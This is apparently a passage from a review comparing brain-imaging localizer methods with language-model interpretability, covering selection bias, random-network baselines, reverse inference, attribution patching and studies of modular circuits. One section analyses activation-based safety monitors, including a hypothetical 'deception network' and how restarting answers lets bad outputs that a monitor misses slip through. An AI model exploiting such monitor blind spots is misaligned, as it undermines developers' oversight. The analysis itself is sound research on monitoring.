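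For a language model, independent data means new texts, and with few texts the distortion can be very large. Researchers often express selectivity as d′, the difference between the average responses in two conditions divided by their standard deviation. With n texts per condition, d′ = t√(2/n). Suppose there are five texts per condition and 100,000 independent units, none of which truly responds more to one condition than the other on average. The highest-scoring unit will typically have a t of about 9.4 by chance, and so a d′ of nearly 6.

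*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen's audit of brain-inspired claims, found a large distortion of this kind in real data. In one representative model, the MLP neurons selected for concepts such as Paris had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but about 2 on new sentences. The paper describes the second value as roughly half the first, but it is about a third. A d′ of 2 would still be a strong preference, but several concepts scored below a baseline made with pseudo-concepts.

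Most of the localizer studies avoid the simplest form of this mistake by testing their units on new material, as Nencka and colleagues did with their held-out run.

### An audit of 17 models

Held-out texts don't help if the ranking rule excludes the units of interest from the start. Wu and colleagues show this in an audit of 17 models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the phrase "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded its MLP neurons. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated strongly with n, at 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out data.

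Brains have number neurons with a bell-shaped response, strongest at a preferred number and weaker on either side. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with n, none of the top ones were bell-shaped, because linear correlation can miss such a response. If a neuron responds with 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 to the numbers 1 to 5, its response depends entirely on the number, but its linear correlation with the number is zero. When they ranked neurons by the fit of a quadratic curve instead, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model, though their share of the top 30 ranged from none to 43 per cent. The on/off regression has a similar limit. It misses a unit whose activation rises for prompts about tumours and falls equally for prompts about inflammation, because the average over all pathology prompts doesn't change.

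The audit also compared responses to "17" and "seventeen" to check whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to quantity or to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, a bell-shaped neuron's responses to digits and to words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. This suggests that the bell-shaped neurons respond partly to quantity. The evidence was weaker in most Qwen models.

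The choice of ranking rule affected whether the models appeared to have separate units for Chinese and English. With the ranking by estimated effect described earlier, disabling Chinese-selective units impaired Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Only five also showed the reverse when English-selective units were disabled, and so had a full double dissociation. A combined test that adds the two differences was still significant in all 17.

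These results fit together if Chinese is more fragile than English. Suppose that disabling either set of units raises the prediction error on Chinese by f more than on English, and adds a further s to the error on the language the units are selective for. Disabling the Chinese units then gives a difference of s + f in the expected direction, while disabling the English units gives s − f. In Llama-3.1-70B, the published differences are 8.8 and −4.2, so s = 2.3 and f = 6.5. On this account, the units are somewhat specific to their language, but the English test doesn't show it because Chinese is more fragile. The combined test adds the two differences, which cancels f and leaves 2s.

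When Wu and colleagues instead chose units by how much more active they were in one language, Chinese-selective and English-selective units each passed in seven of nine models. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry between the languages reverses, but with equal counts it disappears. At least five models must have passed both tests, so the simpler ranking by activation, which resembles a localizer, gave a more brain-like result than the ranking by estimated effect. Each test used only 12 sentences per language, which adds to the uncertainty.

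The audit's longest analysis concerns steering. Wu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over sentences about a concept and subtracted the average over neutral sentences, which amounts to taking the on/off difference for every unit in a layer at once. They then added this vector to the residual stream while the model processed a neutral prompt, and measured whether words related to the concept became more likely than words related to a control concept. For the Paris vector, they used English and Chinese sentences, some of which described the city without naming it.

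Steering seemed to work better as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters when the vector's length was not adjusted and a simpler measure of success was used. But the vector's length varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the residual stream's, with no clear relation to model size, so steering was stronger in some models than in others. Wu and colleagues then set the strength relative to the residual stream and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength. Steering still worked in every model, but there was no significant trend with model size. The estimated gain was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

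Wu and colleagues attribute the apparent trend to three choices (the units of strength, the measure of success, and the fixed layer and strength) and say that correcting any one of them removes it. The evidence for this is thin. In a follow-up with the better measure, the interval for uncorrected strength and a fixed layer ran from −0.02 to 0.62, which barely includes zero. With both corrected, it ran from −2.87 to 4.05, too wide to rule out much. They also acknowledge that earlier steering research had not claimed such a trend.

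In one experiment, forcing the single neuron most selective for a concept to a chosen value made the model's output worse but did not make the model mention the concept. Adding the vector for the whole layer did. A neuron can therefore distinguish texts about Paris from other texts even if changing its value doesn't make the model write about Paris.

### The dead salmon and the random network

A direct way to test a method is to apply it to something that cannot have the property the method is meant to detect. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They alternated 10 seconds of photographs with 12 seconds of rest and analysed the data using a standard GLM with a haemodynamic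 response.

At a threshold of p < 0.001, without correction for multiple tests, one cluster of active voxels appeared in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so this threshold would produce about 130 false positives. Both clusters disappeared when Bennett and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, even at a lenient level of 25 per cent. They counted 260 papers with GLM analyses in the 2008 volumes of the journal *NeuroImage*, of which only 193 used such a correction. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

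The nearest equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and recorded its activations for 300 film-review sentences. Without correction, some combinations of units correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

A correction removes this error, but a random network, unlike the dead salmon, does respond to its input, because different words produce different activations. Some differences between conditions in a random network are therefore real and will remain after any correction, even though they have nothing to do with what a model learns.

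The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on B random versions of the model and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The researchers applied this test to probes, small statistical models trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words.

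This affects the one finding that Wu and colleagues consider fully robust. In all 17 models, a probe could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, explaining about 43 to 68 per cent of the variance. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities as a baseline, the probe explained almost none of it. They argue that the result is robust because they did not intervene on the models or select single neurons to get it.

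Shuffling shows that the activations contain geographical information, but not that the model's layers put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran a similar test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. When the researchers kept these vectors but randomised all the layers above them, the explained variance fell to about 38 per cent at the last layer. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they contribute, but much of the "world map" is present before the first layer. The two studies used different models, places and ways of averaging, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

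Each baseline answers a different question about a localizer.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it means if the real model does better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled condition labels | Any link between texts and conditions | The conditions differ in some way |
| Random weights throughout | Everything learned in training | Training contributes to the difference |
| Random layers, original word vectors | What the layers have learned | The layers add something to the word vectors |
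| Random rotation of the residual stream | The model's original coordinates | The original coordinates have a special role |

Nencka and colleagues included two controls with random material, but ran both on the trained model. If Galactica with random weights were given the same prompts, some of its units would probably also respond differently to pathology than to other topics, because the prompts contain different words. Comparing the number and repeatability of such units in the two models would show how much of the pathology network depends on training.

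### From an active network back to a task

Suppose a pathology network passes all these tests. Researchers might then want to use it in reverse, by concluding from its activity that the model is doing pathology. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. That pathology activates the network does not mean that only pathology does, so the conclusion doesn't follow logically. It can still be probable, depending on how selective the network is. Writing X for the process and Z for activity in the network, Bayes' theorem gives

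P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe traditionally associated with language. In a database of published brain scans, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8 per cent). Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a task involves language by about 2.3. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by convention a value below 3 is weak evidence. It would raise an initial estimate of 50 per cent to only 69 per cent. Smaller regions were more informative, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

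For the pathology network, it is critical to know how often it becomes active when the model is not doing pathology. The Galactica experiment provides little evidence about this, because the model never did pathology in the sense of making a diagnosis. The network might be active when the model translates a medical text, writes a hospital scene for a novel or declines to give medical advice. It also overlapped with the network for medical imaging. Conversely, the model might correctly interpret a patient's everyday description of a lump without using the words that activate the network.

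The same confusion between topic and action would affect the monitoring that Nencka and colleagues propose, in which software censors or restarts an answer when a network associated with bad behaviour becomes active. If developers found a "deception network" by comparing deceptive answers with honest ones, it might respond to deception as a topic, and so also become active when the model honestly explains how a fraud works. To rule this out, developers would have to include honest answers about deception in the control texts.

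Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of bad answers and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of good ones. An alarm then has a Bayes factor of 19, which counts as strong evidence that the answer is bad, but most alarms can still be false if bad answers are rare.

| Share of answers that are bad | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

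Such a monitor can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. If one answer in ten is bad and the software restarts until the monitor raises no alarm, the share of bad answers falls to about 0.6 per cent. But if a particular prompt leads to a bad answer nine times out of ten, about a third of the accepted answers will still be bad, because restarting also gives the model more chances to produce one that the monitor misses. This calculation assumes that each restart is independent. If the monitor always misses a certain kind of bad answer, restarting will make that kind more common among the accepted answers.

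Selectivity is much easier to measure in language models than in brains. Poldrack had to estimate it from 749 published papers with coarse labels such as "language" and "memory". Developers can run a model on millions of texts, including ones they expect to cause false alarms, and count how often the network is active without the behaviour.

Researchers can also use activations to choose between explanations that make different predictions, an approach Henson (2006) calls forward inference. If the pathology network tracks vocabulary, it should respond to sentences about prison cells and tissue paper but not to the everyday description of a lump. If it tracks subject matter, it should do the opposite.

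## Tests by causal methods: do the located networks carry out the task?

Neurologists first learned which brain regions language depends on by studying people with damage to those regions. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains why lesions are also informative in language models: activation shows which regions take part in a task, while lesions show which ones are necessary for it. The localizer studies disabled units, but chose them by activation. Two recent studies also test whether a model has separate networks for separate abilities, but choose the parts by their estimated effect on the model's answer. Their results seem to conflict.

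### Minimal pairs and circuits

Both studies use minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in one detail and require different answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". A typical score m for this task is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. The two prompts share nearly all their words, so comparing them cancels much of what confounds a contrast between sentences and nonwords.

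In activation patching, researchers test one part of the model by running the first prompt but giving that part the activation it had on the second. If m falls, the part carried information that the model used to choose the verb. The substituted value is one the model produces, which avoids the main objection to setting units to zero.

A circuit has to pass a harder test. Hanna and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, describe a model as a graph. Its nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention step), and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough for the task when all the other edges carry activations from the second prompt. Its faithfulness is

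F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the score of the intact model, m_∅ is the score when every edge carries the wrong prompt's activations, and m_C is the score when only the circuit's edges carry the right ones. If these are 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, the circuit recovers 1.3 of the 1.5 points between m_∅ and m, so F is about 0.87.

If disabling units makes a model fail a task, the task requires those units, but it may require others too. Faithfulness (F) tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Researchers can also run the circuit for one task on another and calculate F there, a comparison that isn't possible with brain imaging. This cross-task faithfulness is high if the first circuit contains most of what the second task requires.

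### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching every part separately takes one run of the model per part and example. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) used a similarly direct approach on two small models, zeroing parts and checking the effect on BLiMP's sentence pairs. A large model has more than a million MLP neurons, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient of m with respect to every neuron at once. The score of a neuron with activation z is

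attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂m/∂z

The gradient says how much m would change if z rose slightly. Here are four invented neurons.

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

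If all four neurons are equally noisy, a contrast between plural and singular subjects would rank neuron B first, but its attribution is close to zero because the choice of verb hardly depends on it. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but doesn't distinguish the two prompts. Neuron D favours singular verbs, so its low activation after "keys" helps the model choose "are".

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose m = max(0, z − 3), where z is a neuron's activation, and z is 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The true effect of the swap is 2. The estimate is 4 if it uses the gradient at z = 5, which is 1, and 0 if it uses the gradient at z = 1, which is 0. Averaging the gradient from z = 1 to z = 5 gives 0.5, which yields the correct answer of 2. Hanna and colleagues used a method of this kind, integrated gradients, because they consider the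 plain version often inaccurate.

How well the plain version works depends on the model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with real patching of attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods largely agreed on which heads mattered most but agreed less on the full ranking. In the robot-control model π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation between estimated and actual effects (r = 0.09). Top-scoring neurons are therefore candidates that researchers still need to test by intervening.

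### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues tested the distinction between formal and functional competence from Mahowald and colleagues' review of language and thought. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word forms and word categories. Functional competence means using language for tasks that also draw on other abilities, such as reasoning, recalling facts or following a story. The brain's language network mainly supports formal competence.

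The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, "never" versus "ever", naming a category (roses are a type of flower), and forming the plural or singular of invented words. The five functional tasks included recalling a country's capital, working out who received an object, and tracking which box contains what. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. They used 500 examples per task and five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the largest their methods could handle. For each task, they kept adding the edges with the largest estimated effects until the circuit was at least 85 per cent faithful. The average circuit ranged from 0.7 per cent of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3 per cent for a task about coloured objects.

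They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Formal circuits overlapped little with functional ones, as we would expect if the model had a separate language network. But they overlapped hardly more with one another, so their edges don't form a single network for formal language. Overlap was higher between tasks with more specific similarities. It reached 0.43 between the circuits for recalling capitals and for the reverse task, and averaged 0.27 among those for three tasks about following a situation.

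Part of the overlap comes from what Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. Every MLP in the model belonged to every circuit, and most of the edges shared by all circuits ran from one MLP to another. Removing these shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap across all pairs only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The division between formal and functional tasks appears only in cross-task faithfulness. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The same happened when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs. The formal tasks can group together despite low overlap between their circuits because overlap counts every edge equally, so two circuits may share a few important edges and differ in hundreds of minor ones. Overlap is also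 lower when circuits differ in size. A circuit with 0.7 per cent of the edges has an overlap of only 0.24 with one that has 3 per cent, even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

The values are small. At the median of 0.11, the circuit for one formal task recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. Formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble functional ones, but the study doesn't support the idea that a single mechanism carries out all the formal tasks.

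### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, divided functional abilities further and reached a much more positive conclusion. Their co-author Evelina Fedorenko led the development of the localizer for the brain's language network. The team assembled 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a human brain network. The domains were language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code, matched to the multiple demand network), physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Their six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

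For each task, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, and dropped the task if the model did so on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. They calculated plain attribution scores for the MLP neurons at the last token before the answer, summed them over all pairs, and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then compared the selected sets using the same overlap measure as Hanna and colleagues.

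The neurons' effects were tested by selecting neurons on one task and disabling them during a second task, whose prompts come in pairs. Disabling a neuron meant replacing its value on one prompt with its value on the other prompt in the pair. This table gives the losses in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
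|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 46 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The same pattern held in each of the six models. This method found neurons whose disruption hurt related tasks much more than unrelated ones, whereas localizers for arithmetic and theory of mind had mostly failed. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation effects are in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15 for the two directions of the comparison).

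The averages in the last row weight every pair of tasks equally. Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally would lower the average within-domain loss from 25.9 points to 19.1, which is still far above the loss across domains.

If two sets of equal size overlap by 12.9 per cent, each shares about 23 per cent of its neurons with the other. Two tasks in the same domain therefore rely mostly on different top neurons. Sets from different domains share about 6 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random sets, so the domains are far from fully separate.

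The researchers also clustered the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the researchers set the number of clusters to four, so the match supports how they sorted the tasks but gives little evidence about whether four is the right number of domains.

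### Sensitivity to the method of ablation

Swapping in values from the other prompt is a severe intervention on related tasks, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, but it can be very mild on unrelated tasks. Suppose an arithmetic neuron has the same activation whether a duck or an iron chain falls into the water. Swapping the values then changes nothing, even if the model can't answer physics questions without that neuron. A small loss across domains might therefore mean only that the neuron's activation is similar on both prompts.

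Replacing each neuron's value with its average or with zero avoids this problem. Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell below, the first number is the loss in the neurons' own domain and the second is the loss in the other domains.

| Domain | Value from the other prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
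| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation between domains remains. Even zero ablation hardly affects other domains, so a general breakdown of the model can't explain the separation. But the losses within domains are much smaller. The model does nearly as well on physical reasoning when the selected neurons are fixed at their averages, so it mostly doesn't need the information they carry. The larger losses in the first column show that false information in these neurons can cause errors.

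Han and colleagues describe their method as circuit analysis, but unlike Hanna and colleagues, they didn't test whether the selected neurons are enough to perform a task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes of its own experiments on attention heads that restoring a response by patching parts of the full model doesn't prove that those parts would suffice on their own. The neurons in the 46-task study also depend on attention steps that the analysis didn't compare between tasks.

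One example looks like the double dissociation that neurologists report. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from a fresh one. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions when its physics neurons were set to zero. The researchers disabled 5 per cent of neurons here, fifty times as many as in the main analysis. At that level, the effects on benchmarks were less selective, with scores falling by an average of 43 points in the targeted domain and 17 points in other domains.

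### Could the prompts explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain also share words. Physical questions mention materials and social ones mention people. Neurons that respond only to subject matter might therefore produce the same groups. Han and colleagues used two controls to address this.

The first was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 per cent of language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of reasoning pairs. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's figure fell to 1.6. Since GPT-2 also represents words about people and objects, the researchers conclude that the finer division into reasoning domains depends on being able to do the tasks.

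This control is weaker than it looks. GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1 per cent is only 37 neurons, and the overlap between such small sets is noisy. GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability, and a large model might respond more consistently to a prompt's subject matter or format whether or not it reasons. The paper calls the effect in GPT-2 "an order of magnitude weaker" than in any large model, but the standardised effect size in GPT-2 was 0.37, about half the smallest value among the large models (0.68).

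For the second control, the researchers tried to recover the domains from direct measures of prompt similarity. The best of four measures, a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, reached a Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neuron overlap. The input vectors of Qwen2.5-32B reached only 0.04. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for any one of these measures. The coefficient was 0.38 to 0.47 with the three simpler measures but 0.14 with the sentence model, so shared domain predicts less of the overlap after adjusting for a better measure of meaning.

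All four measures were based on the prompts, not the answers. But the attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, where some neurons probably just promote a kind of word. All of the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that raise the scores of number tokens would link arithmetic with code regardless of the reasoning that came before. To separate the effects of reasoning and answer type, researchers could write yes-or-no questions for every domain and check whether the neurons still group by domain.

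Prompt templates are another possible link between the tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks give the model two worked examples and then a third case to label, as do at least three of the social tasks. Some of the shared neurons may help the model follow this format. But such neurons should also link physical tasks to social ones, and the clustering mostly kept the two groups apart.

Some of the 46 tasks are near-copies of each other, so they are not independent evidence. Two-number addition, three-number addition and both kinds of multiplication each appear once in digits and once in words. The significance test shuffles domain labels among single tasks, which treats these near-copies as independent, much as the Galactica regressions treated tokens from one prompt. But only 63 of the 190 pairs within formal reasoning are of the same type (both arithmetic, both logic or both code), and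 Han and colleagues report that tasks of different types within a domain also share more neurons than tasks from different domains. That result is better evidence for a broad formal-reasoning network than the overall average.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ more in how much language tasks overlap with other domains than in how much they overlap with each other. Overlap between language and other domains was 11 per cent in the earlier study and 1 per cent in the later one. Overlap between language tasks had a median of 15 per cent in the earlier study and an average of 9.9 per cent in the later one.

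This is probably partly because the two studies compared different parts of the model. Hanna and colleagues compared edges, including those of a backbone that every task used, while Han and colleagues compared neurons inside the MLPs. Two tasks can need the same MLP, and so share its edges, but rely on different neurons within it. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with finer units, they found low overlap between all tasks, but those units were coordinates of each component's output, not MLP neurons.

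Thresholds matter too. When Han and colleagues widened their selection, the contrast between domains faded.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

The last row resembles the earlier study's 15 and 11 per cent. Hanna and colleagues had to include enough of the model to perform the task, including parts that many tasks need. A strict cutoff leaves these parts out and keeps the neurons most specific to the task. Both results could therefore be true of the same model, if specialised neurons rank highest and shared ones rank lower.

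The later study's choice of tasks also favours a tighter language group. Six of its eight language tasks concern agreement or singular and plural forms, and three of these are versions of determiner–noun agreement, for which Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found especially high overlap. The earlier study's language tasks were more varied.

Finally, the smallest model in the later study is three times the size of the largest in the earlier one, so specialisation might grow with size or ability. Running both analyses on the same models and tasks would show which of these differences matters.

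Overlap between neurons may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on several tasks, including responding away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, no choice of neurons to disable gave a clear double dissociation between these two tasks. The score was 0.00 when neurons were ranked by their response and 0.08 for the best assignment an algorithm could find. It rose to 0.37 after a suitable rotation of the activations, because the network separated the tasks along directions that spanned many neurons.

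Saha and colleagues report a similar separation of grammar and meaning in language models. They tested whether each set of directions could be used to pick out sentences with the same structure or the same meaning. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. Their work still weakens any argument that infers shared processing from shared neurons, including the negative half of Hanna and colleagues' result.

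### A general principle or a product of the tasks?

Han and colleagues conclude that if brains and language models independently arrive at the same division of labour, that division may be a good solution to the problem of intelligence. Similarly, bats and birds evolved wings independently, which suggests that wings are a good solution to flight. Specialised brain regions are often explained as a way to save energy, since only a few neurons have to be active at a time. But training a language model doesn't penalise active neurons, so specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. The researchers suggest that it arises because it reduces interference. A model that follows a detective story has to track motives and bullet trajectories at once, and separate neurons keep the two from getting mixed up. They also let the model learn more about one without disturbing the other.

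No experiment in the study tests this explanation. It would predict, for example, that a model trained on texts in which the domains never occur together would specialise less.

The comparison with wings requires two independent origins, but language models learn from text that people wrote. Physics textbooks, novels and computer code differ in vocabulary, style and the kinds of answers they call for. A model trained to predict such text may develop separate neurons for each kind of writing, and these neurons would line up with human abilities because people wrote about those abilities separately. This would be real specialisation, but weaker evidence for a principle that holds for all intelligent systems.

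The match to the brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been "directly tested against neural responses", and that they assigned these tasks to networks based on what researchers generally believe about each network. No one has shown, for instance, that judging whether toffee dissolves activates the same human network as judging whether a ball will bounce. If scans put some tasks in a different network, the models' groups could match the brain less or more closely than the reported index indicates. Han and colleagues also propose using the models to predict which networks a new task will activate in people.

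*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* links cognitive skills to parts of models and finds clusters with distinct skill patterns. These clusters lack the strong localisation of some biological systems, and the paper compares their organisation to that of bird and small mammal brains, which is more distributed.

The 46-task study appeared in August 2026 and seems to have no published reply or independent replication yet. It also appears that no one has compared neurons selected by a brain-imaging contrast with neurons selected by attribution in the same model on the same tasks. The closest comparison is the test of Chinese and English units in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. Its only conclusion that held when the ranking changed was that most models have some language-specific structure.
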